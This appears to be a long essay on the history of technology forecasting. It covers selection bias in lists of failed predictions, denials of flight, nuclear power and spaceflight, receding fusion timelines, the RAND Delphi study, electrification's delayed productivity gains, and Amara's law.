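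Metcalfe's prediction is easier to grade because he named a year. He wrote in InfoWorld in 1995 that the internet would collapse in 1996, and it did not. Scientific American's *Use It Better* recounts that he later put a copy of the column in a blender at a conference and drank it.

Krugman misremembered where he had published his prediction. He told Business Insider in 2013 that it came from a playful piece for the New York Times Magazine, written as if from a century later. Snopes found that piece, but the line wasn't in it. He had written the line for Red Herring, a technology magazine, in June 1998. He then told Snopes that he must have written it quickly and "got it wrong". His mistake is a good reason to be cautious about Olsen's explanation too, since people can misremember the context of what they said even when they admit the error.

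The line was one of six forecasts printed with Krugman (1998), *Why most economists' predictions are wrong*, an article that criticized earlier forecasters for expecting too much of technology. Krugman based the forecast on a flaw he saw in Metcalfe's law, the rule that the number of possible connections in a network grows with the square of the number of users. Ten times as many users means about a hundred times as many pairs, as with the telephones on the New Haven exchange. Krugman objected that "most people have nothing to say to each other", so most of those connections would be worthless.

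This is a reasonable objection to using the law as a measure of value. If each user only ever wants to contact 50 people, ten times as many users will make ten times as many useful connections, not a hundred times. But it does not show that growth would slow drastically, because the network would be just as useful to each new user as to the last. It also leaves out other uses of the internet, such as shopping and looking things up. The number of internet users grew from about 361 million in 2000 to nearly two billion in 2010, according to Quartz.

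People who quote only Krugman's fax machine forecast are choosing his most embarrassing one, but the other five did little better. The economist Joshua Gans graded all six in Digitopoly's *Can economists forecast technological progress?* (2014) and judged five wrong, including the prediction that the phrase "information economy" would sound silly within ten years. He thought it was too early to judge the remaining one, which predicted a shortage of raw materials within twenty years, although Econlib (2010) had already counted it as correct because prices had risen.

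### Why a list cannot give an error rate

Gans graded every forecast in the article, so he could say how often Krugman was wrong. A list of bad predictions includes only failures, so it can't show how often forecasters are wrong. Suppose experts make 1,000 public forecasts and an editor prints the ten most embarrassing. The page would look much the same whether 100 or 500 of the forecasts were wrong, though the examples might be slightly sillier with 500. Readers learn only that at least ten of the forecasts, or 1%, failed.

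A small random sample of forecasts is better evidence of how often forecasts fail than a long list of failures, however carefully somebody has checked the quotations. In a sample of ten, one forecast would be wrong on average if a tenth of all forecasts were wrong, and five if half were. The chance of finding five or more wrong would be less than 0.2% in the first case and about 62% in the second.

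Lists can also mislead readers about the direction of the errors. Scientific American's list opens with seven quotations, all dismissing something that later succeeded, such as television, communications satellites or Apple's telephone. Readers find such remarks funny because they use the thing the speaker dismissed. Someone who correctly dismissed a product gets no credit, since most people have forgotten the product. Readers could easily conclude that experts usually expect too little of new technology, when the editor would have left out the dismissals that proved right. Optimistic quotations also need checking. The artificial intelligence researcher Marvin Minsky, for example, disputed a famous one from 1970.

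### People known for their hits

Admirers of successful forecasters make the same mistake in reverse, by selecting predictions that came true. Quartz praises Gates for describing a "wallet PC" in 1995, a pocket computer that would send messages, store photographs and show its owner's location. He also expected viewers to choose programmes on demand. Scientific American lists other forecasts by Gates. In 1987 he predicted that the OS/2 operating system would be perhaps the most important program of all time, in 2002 that tablet PCs would be the most popular kind of PC sold in America within five years, and in 2004 that spam would be "solved" within two years. Gates looks like a visionary in the first article and a poor forecaster in the second, but neither shows how often he was right.

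A single correct call is weak evidence of skill when many people are making bold predictions. If 1,000 people each make one forecast that has a 1% chance of coming true, about ten will be right by luck alone. Those ten will attract press coverage and offer explanations for their success. We can find out whether any of them has skill by recording their next twenty forecasts before the results come in.

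Forecasters who advertise only their hits create the same problem on purpose. A forecaster who got 10 of 50 predictions right and one who got 10 of 12 right can each publish a brochure listing ten successes. Their hit rates are 20% and 83%, but a client who sees only the brochures cannot tell which forecaster is more accurate.

Explanations drawn from such selections are no more reliable. Quartz concludes that the best forecasters of the 1990s understood the technology well enough to work out what it would make possible, while the worst assumed its current limits would last. This may be true, but the writer knew the outcomes before judging the reasoning. Stoll understood networks well, as Quartz acknowledges, and Gates presumably understood tablets. In a fair test, somebody would rate the reasoning behind each forecast without knowing which had come true.

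### What a single case can establish

One authentic case disproves the claim that experts never make a certain kind of mistake. Metcalfe had invented one of the main ways of connecting computers, yet he was wrong about how the internet would fare the next year. His error does not show that experts forecast worse than other people. Showing that would require comparing both groups on the same questions.

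Unlike an invented quotation, which has no reasoning behind it, a real prediction can also show how somebody reached the wrong answer, if the original text survives. The Hustle's *Newsweek in 1995* quotes Stoll's complaints that reading a book on a computer was an unpleasant chore and that nobody could take a laptop to the beach. Both complaints were fair in 1995, but he treated them as reasons why people would never read on screens, without asking how much lighter and clearer the screens might become.

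David Pogue, who compiled Scientific American's list, included a mistake of his own. In 2006 he wrote that Apple would "probably never" make a cell phone, because Steve Jobs would not let the phone companies control its design, as they did with every other phone. Pogue was right about Jobs, but he did not expect a phone company to give up that control. Cingular gave it up in exchange for five years as the phone's only seller.

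## Forecasts that something could not be done

Pogue left some room for error when he wrote that Apple would "probably never" make a phone. Other forecasters have declared that something could never be done. Such a claim gives success zero probability at any future date, so one success refutes it, and no number of years without one can confirm it. Respected scientists made claims like this, or came close to it, about flight, nuclear energy and travel to the Moon. Several explained their reasoning, which makes it possible to find their mistakes.

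### Flight

Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known American astronomers of his time, argued against flying machines in *McClure's Magazine* in September 1901 and again in the *Independent* on 22 October 1903. He later merged the two articles into a chapter of his book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906).

Newcomb's main argument was that larger flying machines are harder to keep in the air. If a builder doubles every dimension of a machine, its weight rises eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square foot of wing must hold up twice as much. In the McClure's article *Is the Airship Coming?* (Newcomb, 1901), he concluded that the first successful machine would be made by a watchmaker and would carry "nothing heavier than an insect". He thought carrying a man would require "some new metal or some new force".

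The scaling law is correct, but it does not show where the limit lies. Lift also grows with the square of speed, so the doubled machine could stay up by flying about 41% faster (4 × 1.41² ≈ 8), if its engine could drive it that fast. Above some size, no available engine will be good enough. Whether a machine carrying a man exceeds that size depends on how much engines weigh for their power, and Newcomb gave no figures. Engines were improving quickly. The engineer Octave Chanute, introducing Wilbur Wright's talk *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901), said that the weight of steam engines had fallen from 60 pounds per horsepower to 10 in fifteen years.

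Newcomb also admitted that his law applied only to machines built "on the same model throughout". Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that a designer could avoid it by changing the model. Newcomb agreed, but the only alternative he pursued was to combine many tiny machines, and he could not see how to harness them together. He had written in 1901 that he might have hope if somebody found a metal so stiff and light that a sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick would be rigid and weigh no more than a ton. Chanute had already built a glider that needed no such metal. Its two wings, one above the other, were braced like a truss bridge, so much of its strength came from the arrangement of its parts. The Wrights adopted this design and covered their wings with cloth.

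The Wright brothers knew about the scaling problem from childhood. Wright and Wright's *The Early History of the Airplane* describes how they built larger and larger copies of a toy helicopter and were astonished that the bigger ones flew worse.

Newcomb's other main objection was that nobody could land. In a passage from the Independent, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024), he imagines a pilot kept up only by his speed of "several hundred feet per second" and asks, "How is he ever going to stop?" In the book version, he gets a speed of this order by assuming a flat wing ten feet square. A larger, curved wing can fly much more slowly. The Wrights' 1901 glider had about three times that wing area, and they had landed its smaller predecessor at just over 20 miles an hour without hurting the pilot or damaging the machine. The German experimenter Otto Lilienthal had made about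 2,000 glides before he died in a fall in 1896. Newcomb wrote that no inventor had yet set down on paper a successful way of landing, but Wilbur Wright had described the brothers' landings to a society of engineers two years earlier.

Newcomb always allowed that a new discovery might change matters. Today in Science History quotes him in the Independent as thinking it "quite likely" that the twentieth century would find natural forces that let people fly between continents. In the book he called this only "not impossible". His strongest statement, also in the book, was that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could carry people long distances through the air, and that the proof was as complete as any in physics. When the book appeared, the Wrights had been flying for more than two years, though few people had watched them. Newcomb died in 1909. When Harry Atwood flew from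 St. Louis to New York in 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* cited the statement against him.

A flying machine built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac River on 7 October 1903. Two days later, a New York Times editorial called the attempt a "ridiculous fiasco", as quoted by IFLScience. The writer reasoned from evolution, supposing that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to evolve easy flight, and a bird with none ten thousand. EAA's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule* reprints the passage in which he then estimated that mathematicians and mechanics might need "from one million to ten million years" to build a machine that could fly. The Wrights flew 69 days after the editorial was published.

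The estimate may have been partly a joke, but its comparison with evolution fails. Evolution preserves useful variations over many generations, whereas the Wrights built testing machines and measured the air pressure on nearly 50 wing shapes at 19 angles each between one gliding season and the next. The writer was right about Langley, though. American Heritage concludes that his machine "could not possibly fly", and Pessimists Archive's *When the Wright Brothers Proved the NYtimes Wrong* notes that it barely flew even after another aviator had redesigned it.

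Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright* quotes Wright's confession that in 1901 he told his brother that man "would not fly for fifty years". The page gives no source, and other accounts say that he told Orville on the train home from Kitty Hawk that August that man would not fly within a thousand years. He had reason to be discouraged, since their new glider had produced about a third of the lift they had calculated. Yet in a talk that September he said that once somebody had solved balance and steering, "the age of flying machines will have arrived". The fifty-year forecast probably reflected his disappointment more than a considered estimate.

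His considered view was also partly wrong. He told the engineers that the problem of building wings was largely solved, but the brothers soon had to discard the published tables of air pressure and make their own. Although he was closer to success than anyone else, he misjudged how much work was left and which problems remained.

### Nuclear energy

In Leicester on 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that the energy produced by breaking down atoms was "a very poor kind of thing" and that anyone who expected a source of power from it was "talking moonshine". Today in Science History cites the next day's Times for these quotations.

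Rutherford had probably grown tired of newspaper claims about atomic power. After his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton split the atom in Cambridge, one paper announced that their work might multiply the electrical power available to mankind by 160, according to New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest*. Rutherford knew how much energy a nucleus held. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* reports that he feared people might release it before they had learned to live in peace.

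His argument was sound for the experiments he had in mind. Cockcroft and Walton fired protons at lithium. Protons and nuclei both carry a positive charge and repel each other, and almost every proton lost its energy without causing a reaction. Take round numbers close to theirs:

- Each proton carries 0.5 million electronvolts, a unit of energy.
- One proton in 100 million splits a nucleus.
- Each split releases 17 million electronvolts.

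The experimenter then uses 50 trillion electronvolts to release 17 million, about one three-millionth of the energy put in. A better accelerator would not have made up a difference that large.

Rutherford's forecast was wrong because it assumed that the experimenter must supply every projectile. According to Europhysics News (2011), he was right about a single reaction, but a chain reaction changes the calculation. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist in London, read a report of the speech and, by his own later account, thought of a chain reaction within days, while crossing a street. The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered in Rutherford's laboratory the year before, has no charge, so nuclei do not repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons each time it absorbed one, the reaction would supply its own projectiles.

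The growth of a nuclear chain reaction depends on the average number of further reactions that each reaction causes, and hardly at all on the energy needed to start it. If the average is below one, the chain dies out. If it is two, the number of reactions doubles at every step, and after 80 steps a single neutron has led to more than 10²⁴ reactions, enough to split every atom in about half a kilogram of uranium.

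Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934, which is better evidence that he had the idea early than his story of thinking of it while crossing a street. But he did not know which element would work, or whether any would. At the end of that year Albert Einstein was still telling reporters that splitting atoms by bombardment was like shooting birds in the dark in a country with few birds. This was the same argument as Rutherford's, and it also overlooked the possibility of a chain reaction.

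The missing fact came at the end of 1938, when Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split. Early in 1939 the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Enrico Fermi, who had done some of the first neutron experiments on uranium, about the danger of a chain reaction. Fermi called it a "remote possibility", and when Rabi asked what he meant by remote, he said, "Ten per cent." Rabi answered that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it.

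The exchange comes from Szilard's recollections, so the wording may not be exact. Whether or not ten per cent was a good estimate, Fermi gave the possibility some weight, and he tested it. Within weeks, teams that included Fermi and Szilard had detected the extra neutrons, and on 2 December 1942 Fermi's group started the first self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago. A reactor first generated electricity in 1951.

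### A voyage to the Moon

Lee de Forest invented an amplifying vacuum tube that made long-distance telephony and broadcasting practical. In February 1957 newspapers quoted him as saying that a manned voyage to the Moon and back "will never occur regardless of all future advances". This was a broader claim than Newcomb's, which ruled out flight only by known means. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite that October, and American astronauts walked on the Moon in July 1969.

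De Forest gave no calculation, but the British professor A. W. Bickerton did in 1926, when he argued that no projectile could reach the Moon. Escaping the Earth takes a speed of about seven miles a second. A gram of anything moving that fast has about 15,000 calories of energy, but a gram of nitroglycerine releases only about 1,500. Bickerton concluded that the explosive could not escape the Earth's gravity even with nothing to carry.

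Both numbers are about right. But the explosive does not have to leave the Earth. A rocket burns most of its fuel early and throws the exhaust backwards, and only a small part of the original mass needs to escape. The Russian teacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published the relevant formula in 1903:

starting mass ÷ final mass = e^(v/u)

Here v is the speed the rocket must gain and u is the speed of its exhaust. With v at 11.2 kilometres a second and u at 3, the ratio is about 42, before allowing for air resistance and the pull of gravity during the climb. A rocket with a mass of 42 tons at launch for each ton it sends away from the Earth is hard to build but physically possible.

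### Clarke's two types of error

The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke discussed forecasts like these in two essays called "Hazards of Prophecy", in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), and divided the mistakes into two types. In a failure of nerve, forecasters have all the relevant facts but refuse to accept the conclusion that follows. In a failure of imagination, they reason correctly from what is known but do not allow for a decisive fact that is still undiscovered.

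Clarke gave Newcomb and Bickerton as examples of failures of nerve. De Forest belongs with them, because by early 1957 both superpowers had announced plans to launch satellites and engineers knew how to make larger rockets. Clarke treated Rutherford's forecast as a failure of imagination, because nobody knew about fission in 1933, and Einstein's remark fits there too. Fermi's estimate was neither type of failure, because he gave a probability that the vital fact would be discovered. Wilbur Wright's forecast of fifty years was too pessimistic about when people would fly, but he had told Chanute in 1900 that he believed flight was possible.

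Some cases are harder to classify because doing so requires judging in hindsight how much remained to be discovered. Rutherford knew about the neutron, and Szilard needed no new fact to think of a chain reaction, so one could accuse Rutherford of a failure of nerve about the principle. Newcomb did not have all the facts, because the published air-pressure tables were unreliable and the Wrights had to correct them to design a good wing.

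Clarke's types still suggest two useful checks for anyone about to call something impossible. The first is whether people have already met each requirement separately, as engine makers and glider builders had by 1903. The second is what kind of discovery would overturn the argument. In 1933, Rutherford might have named a reaction that produces its own projectiles. Nobody knew then whether one existed, but asking would have shown him how much his conclusion depended on there being none.

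### One design and all possible designs

An engineer can show that a machine is feasible with one working design, but a critic who calls it impossible must rule out every design, including those nobody has thought of yet. Critics usually find a serious fault in each design that people are discussing. Langley's machine could not fly and a proton beam could not run a power station, but neither fact ruled out other designs.

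Failed attempts are still some evidence that a thing cannot be done. Suppose someone in 1903 thinks there is a 50% chance that flight is feasible with existing means, and that if it is, each serious attempt has a 10% chance of success. One more crash should lower the estimate from 50% to about 47%, and ten failures should lower it to about 26%. The Times would have needed far more evidence than Langley's crash to justify its confidence.

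Even that calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, and failures count for less when they share a fixable fault. The Wrights thought that earlier experimenters had failed mainly for lack of practice, and worked out that Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in five years. Ten failures by people who had barely practised are weak evidence of what a practised pilot could do.

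Some arguments that a machine is impossible apply to every design. A perpetual motion machine is supposed to run forever and deliver useful work without any supply of energy. The law of conservation of energy rules this out, because a machine that has completed a cycle and returned to its starting state must have given out as much energy as it took in. This is true whatever wheels or magnets it uses, and centuries of attempts to build one have failed.

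The Wrights complained that the public classed believers in flight with the inventors of perpetual motion. But flight, unlike perpetual motion, had a visible example in birds. In a 1909 deposition that Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers* quotes, Wilbur said that people treated human flight as "the standard of impossibility", and that the great variety of flying animals had persuaded him otherwise. Birds proved that no law of nature forbids a body heavier than air from flying, although, as Newcomb rightly said, they did not prove that a man could fly.

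A forecaster who cites a law of physics may still apply it too broadly. Newcomb called his scaling rule "a law of nature which we are bound to accept", but it holds only for machines of identical shape. Bickerton relied on the conservation of energy but wrongly assumed that the fuel must travel with the load.

In his favourite comparison, Newcomb suggested that flight might be like trisecting an angle, an ancient problem that mathematicians had proved impossible. Their proof has the same limit, because it covers only constructions made with compasses and an unmarked ruler. Archimedes had a method that trisects any angle using a ruler with two marks on it.

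### Denials that held

These stories are not enough to dismiss a claim of impossibility, because many such claims have held and lists of bad predictions leave them out. Newcomb made at least two that held. In 1901 he ridiculed a project, funded by Congress, to make rain in Texas by setting off explosives in the sky. In his book he dismissed the vacuum balloon, a thin, rigid shell that would float once the air was pumped out, because no known material could withstand the pressure. Nobody has yet flown a vacuum balloon, and explosives have never become a way of making rain, although later experimenters had some success by scattering particles in clouds.

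Rutherford's remark also holds if read narrowly, since no power station runs on a beam of protons fired at lithium. Newcomb ended his 1901 article by objecting to people who argued, "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible." That is a bad argument, even though he was wrong about the airplane. Anyone measuring how often forecasts of impossibility fail should count those based on a general law separately from those based on the faults of one design.

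### How soon success followed

The denials are famous partly because some of them failed so quickly.

| Who | Denial or doubt | What happened | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilbur Wright | About August 1901 | First powered flight, 17 December 1903 | 2 years 4 months |
| New York Times | 9 October 1903 | The same flight | 69 days |
| Newcomb | 22 October 1903 | The same flight | 56 days |
| Bickerton | 1926 | First spacecraft to escape the Earth, January 1959 | About 33 years |
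| Rutherford | 11 September 1933 | First chain reaction, December 1942 | 9 years |
| Einstein | December 1934 | The same chain reaction | 8 years |
| Fermi (10% chance) | Early 1939 | The same chain reaction | Less than 4 years |
| De Forest | February 1957 | First Moon landing, July 1969 | 12 years |

The gaps depend on what counts as success. Szilard had only an idea in 1933, though people sometimes say he refuted Rutherford almost at once. The first nuclear electricity, which is closer to the "source of power" Rutherford meant, came 18 years after his forecast. Newcomb's sentence in the 1906 book was about flying "long distances". The Wrights' best flight on their first day covered 852 feet, and they did not fly more than 20 miles until October 1905.

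The shortest gaps between a denial and the achievement also reflect how people choose the examples. Suppose one expert denied the possibility of flight every year from 1804 to 1903. The gaps would range from about a hundred years to a few weeks and average about fifty years, but an editor looking for a good story would choose the shortest. Newcomb's 1901 denial came more than two years before the first flight, but his 1903 article is better known. Denials that still stand have no gap to measure, so they never enter the comparison. People who cite these cases to argue that machine intelligence could arrive without warning are often relying on the most extreme examples.

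Denials also tend to come when a subject is in the news. The Times wrote about flight because Langley had just crashed. It repeated its advice after his second crash on 8 December, urging him, according to American Heritage, to stop wasting his time. Rutherford spoke the year after his colleagues split the atom. Active research makes both success and public denial more likely, so the two will sometimes occur close together even if critics are no worse at forecasting than anyone else.

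## Forecasts of technologies that came late or never came

People quote optimistic forecasts out of context as often as they quote denials, so both need the same checking. Optimistic forecasts can also fail in more ways, because a machine that is supposed to change daily life has to work, be affordable and legal, and find buyers. The table shows four such forecasts and what delayed or prevented each one. Two come from Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), written for the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force.

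| Forecast | What happened | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis Strauss, 1954: the next generation will have electricity "too cheap to meter" | Reactors supply many countries, but homes still have meters | Cost |
| RAND science panel, 1964: controlled fusion power by 1986 | No fusion plant supplies a grid | Physics, then engineering at scale |
| RAND space panel, 1964: a permanent Moon base by 1984 and people on Mars by 2000 | Neither has happened | Cost, and a lack of political will to pay it |
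| Futurists quoted in Time, 1966: shopping by videophone by 2000 | The videophone failed, and people later shopped and made video calls on other devices | Demand |

### Electricity "too cheap to meter"

On 16 September 1954 Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers in New York that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also predicted effortless travel, much longer lives and an end to great famines. He did not say what would generate the electricity, and his defenders later argued that he meant fusion, which releases energy by joining light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones. The commission had a secret fusion programme at the time, which would explain why he did not mention fusion.

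The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, by the agency's historian Thomas Wellock, gives good reasons to think that Strauss's forecast referred to ordinary nuclear fission. Wellock found nothing in Strauss's papers to suggest a hidden reference to fusion, and the rest of the speech dealt with fission. A few days later, radio reporters asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", an early name for fission reactors. He repeated the forecast, and said that the day might be "close at hand" and that he hoped to live to see it (he died in 1974). He was much more cautious when he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, calling fusion power a very long-range prospect and stressing the word "very".

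Strauss told the science writers that he was speaking for himself, and the electricity industry quickly disowned the forecast. The president of one Ohio utility called it "a myth" because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Reactors were also not yet competitive. Even a 1980 industry association article defending Strauss said he understood that nuclear power would not pay for some years.

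If fuel is 20% of a $10 electricity bill, free fuel reduces the bill to $8, because the company still has to pay for the power station, the wires and the repairs. The company also has a reason to keep the meters. Customers who pay a flat fee will use more electricity at the busiest times, so the company will have to build more power stations.

### The receding date of fusion power

Supporters of fusion have also emphasized its cheap fuel. *Fusion* (2024), the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' reprint of a much older article, estimates that deuterium, the heavy hydrogen a fusion reactor would use, would cost less than one percent as much as coal for the same energy. But nobody has yet built a fusion power station.

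People have long joked that fusion is always 30 years away. *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023) tested the joke by collecting 45 publications from 1986 to 2022 that estimated how far away fusion was. The table combines some of these estimates with the RAND forecast and a 1968 prediction by the physicist David Rose, taken from Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy*.

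| Year made | Forecast | Date implied | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | RAND panel's median date for controlled fusion power | 1986 | Missed |
| 1968 | Full-scale development within 5 years, power to the grid 20 to 30 years after that | By about 2003 | Missed |
| 1989 | Large-scale commercial use in 2015 at the earliest, probably 2030 or later | 2030 or later | Open |
| 2005 | Target for a demonstration power plant | 2025 | Missed |
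| 2012 | European plan for fusion electricity | 2050 | Open |
| 2016 | Commercial electricity "probably still 10 years away" | 2026 | No plant yet |
| 2021 | American plan for a working pilot plant | 2040 | Open |

Takeda and colleagues report that researchers put fusion 19.3 years away around 1993, 28.3 years away around 2003, 27.8 around 2013 and 17.8 in 2023. The paper concludes that fusion is getting closer. The estimates imply arrival dates of about 2012, 2031, 2041 and 2041, so the expected date slipped by 19 years in the first decade and almost ten in the second, then stayed the same in the third.

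Over the whole period, the expected wait fell by about 2.5 years per decade for a demonstration plant and 4.3 for a commercial one. The paper calls this progress, but the wait must fall by ten years per decade for the predicted date to stay the same. At those rates, the date moved later by roughly six to seven and a half years every decade. Both trends were also too weak to distinguish from chance.

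The collection has other weaknesses. Several of the 45 publications just repeated the joke, which the collection counts as a forecast of 30 or 50 years. Takeda also works for a fusion company, according to Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always 10 Years Away?*. He told Gizmodo that scientists "now" believe fusion is 17.8 years away, the same figure he had published in 2023. If people keep repeating that figure, the predicted date will move a year later each year.

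For most of the history of fusion power, the main obstacle has been physics. Harvard's Belfer Center explains that researchers spent nearly seventy years trying to get more energy out of a fusion system than they put into it. A power station would also have to run reliably and sell its electricity at a competitive price. Some researchers make their forecasts conditional on funding, and these forecasts are hard to grade because the researchers can always blame a missed date on a lack of money.

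A technology may still arrive even if its predicted date keeps receding. In Physics Today's *Fusion power's future*, a physicist with 60 years in the field recalls the joke that the reactor was 10 years away when the research was 10 years old, and 20 years away when it was 20 years old. He adds that people used to tell the same joke about electric rocket engines, which hundreds of spacecraft now use.

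### The Moon base and the landing on Mars

In 1966, Time's *The Futurists* reported that in a RAND study "82 scientists agreed" that a permanent lunar base would exist long before 2000 and that people would have landed on Mars. This was misleading because RAND had divided the 82 respondents among six panels, and only one dealt with space. Each panel returned an average of 14 or 15 questionnaires per round. About half of the respondents worked for RAND or advised it.

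RAND used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. Those who disagree with the majority explain why. The method is meant to keep forceful speakers from dominating. It did bring the experts' answers closer together, though a group can converge on the wrong date. On questions that RAND repeated, the space panel's typical spread of answers shrank to 63% of its original width.

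"Agreed" was also too strong a word. Each expert named the year by which an event had a 50% chance of happening, and RAND reported the median. Even if the experts were perfectly calibrated, about half of the events should happen after these dates. Gordon and Helmer encouraged the misunderstanding by writing that a lunar base "will have been established" in 1984, although they warned elsewhere that the forecasts were not very reliable.

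The experts were probably overconfident, however. When RAND asked for the year by which they were 90% sure an event would happen, that year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the year by which they gave it a 50% chance. By that rule, an event with an even chance of happening by 1984, twenty years after the study, had a 90% chance of happening by 2000, but the Moon base still does not exist.

The space panel's answers were close together for events within the next 15 years, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the firm timetable of the existing space programme. Its forecasts for later years assumed that governments would keep paying for new missions, and there was already reason to doubt that they would. New Statesman (2022) republished an article from about 1966 which estimated that landing two Americans on the Moon would cost at least $20 billion. Apollo was taking $3 billion of NASA's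 budget of just over $5 billion that year, and the writer doubted that the United States could easily afford to go on to Mars.

Enthusiasm for space travel lasted for a while after the first Moon landing in July 1969. Time's *The Moon Next Mars and Beyond* reported that Vice President Spiro Agnew wanted Americans on Mars by the end of the century, though he admitted that others on his task force might be more cautious. NASA planned nine more Apollo flights to the Moon if it had "sufficient funds", but it flew six, the last in December 1972.

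### The videophone

The futurists in Time's 1966 essay thought that by 2000 a housewife would inspect and price a supermarket's grapefruit by videophone. The essay also mentioned skeptics, who thought remote shopping was "entirely feasible" but would flop because women liked to get out of the house and handle the goods. AT&T introduced a commercial videophone service, the Picturephone, in 1970, but it attracted few customers and the company soon gave up on it.

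Like the early telephone, a videophone was of little use until other people had one. If 1% of households own one, and owners are no more likely to know each other than anyone else, only one pair of households in 10,000 can make a video call (0.01 × 0.01). The early telephone at least did something no other device could, whereas the few people who bought a videophone could already talk more cheaply by telephone. Video calls became common after people had bought computers and mobile phones with cameras for other reasons.

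The skeptics were right about the videophone but wrong about remote shopping. Clifford Stoll made much the same objection to online shops in 1995. Shoppers were willing to buy many things from a photograph and a description, without a live view of the shelf.

Laws restrict the use of some machines that work and attract customers. The Concorde airliner carried passengers faster than sound from 1976 to 2003. The United States had banned supersonic civil flights over land in 1973 because of their noise, so Concorde could use its full speed on few routes. It also burned a lot of fuel.

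### Why a working demonstration is not enough

A demonstration shows that a machine can work at least once, usually with experts looking after it and little concern for cost. Apollo 11 showed that people could reach the Moon if a government spent billions of dollars, but not that any government would keep spending that much. People forecasting self-driving cars and automated radiology later faced a similar gap between demonstrations and everyday use.

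Developers may not know what customers want until they try to sell the product. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) gives the example of VideaHealth, a company whose software finds cavities in dental X-rays. Dentists did not mind the help, but they were won over by a coloured overlay they could show to patients reluctant to have a filling. A test of the software's accuracy would not have revealed this.

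As with the four claims in Carty's forecast, each added condition lowers the chance of overall success. Suppose that a technology must work, scale up, become affordable, get legal approval and attract customers. If each of these five conditions has an 80% chance of being met and they are independent, the chance that all five are met is about 33% (0.8⁵). The technology will probably fail, even though a forecaster who looks at each condition separately will expect it to succeed. A perfect demonstration that the technology works raises the overall chance only to 41%. For the technology to have an 80% chance of success, each condition would need about a 96% chance of being met.

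In practice, conditions are often correlated. A government that badly wants a technology may pay for the research, subsidize the product and change the law. Suppose there is a 50% chance of strong political support, and each condition has a 95% chance of being met with that support and a 65% chance without it. Each condition still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of meeting all five rises from 33% to about 44%. If the conditions are always met or missed together, it is 80%. It could also be lower than 33% if meeting one condition makes another harder to meet, as when safety rules that win legal approval also raise the price.

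Several routes may also lead to the same result. If three independent designs each have a 33% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. But designs are rarely fully independent. If all three need the same customers, and there is a 20% chance that those customers don't exist, the figure falls to about 64%, even if each design's overall chance is still 33%. The calculation also has to be for the right result. The chance that AT&T's videophone would succeed was much lower than the chance that people would one day make video calls by some means.

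Someone who wants to dismiss a forecast can misuse this arithmetic by listing more conditions. Ten conditions at 80% each give only an 11% chance, but some may overlap, and meeting the early ones should usually make the later ones more likely. A fair estimate uses the probability of each condition given that the earlier ones have been met.

### Electric motors in factories

A technology can meet all of these conditions and still take decades to have much effect. In the 1980s many economists wondered why productivity was growing so slowly when computers and other inventions were spreading quickly. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990), the economic historian Paul David looked for an answer in the history of electricity. In a longer version of the paper (David, 1989), he remarked that people in 1900 might well have said that dynamos, the machines that generate electricity, were "everywhere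 but in the economic statistics".

Only 3% of American homes had electric lighting at the turn of the century, about twenty years after the invention of the light bulb, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* (Faster, Please!). Factories that ran on steam used one large engine to turn long shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. Owners had to put certain machines close to the engine, even if this meant moving the product back and forth across the building.

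According to History News Network's summary of David's account, factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric one, and productivity barely improved. The large gains came after they gave workers individual electric motors and rebuilt their factories on a single floor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, and a worker could stop one machine without stopping the rest. Workers also needed more training and different contracts because they now made more of the decisions.

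An owner whose steam-powered factory still made money had good reason to put off rebuilding it for electricity. The largest gains in American manufacturing came in the 1920s, about forty years after the first public power stations opened. Before then, spending on new equipment and training may even have held measured productivity down, because the spending came before any extra output.

A forecaster who said in 1890 that electricity would transform manufacturing within ten years would have been right about the effect but decades too early. Forecasters cannot, however, assume the same forty-year delay for other inventions. David warned against taking the comparison with computers too literally, and the abstract of his working paper *Computer and Dynamo* stresses that such transitions depend on chance and on earlier choices. He also chose a technology that eventually succeeded. Slow early growth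 looks much the same in technologies that later fail, so it is not evidence of a coming boom.

### Amara's law

Amara's law describes this pattern of early disappointment and later success. It is the saying that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. It is named after Roy Amara, who headed the Institute for the Future, a Californian research organization. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates his version to 1978, but Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, says it is unclear when Amara first said it, and that colleagues suggest the 1960s or 1970s.

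In 1965, the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider called it "a modern maxim" that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten. Bill Gates made the same point about two years and ten years in a 1996 edition of his book *The Road Ahead*, according to WIST (2023).

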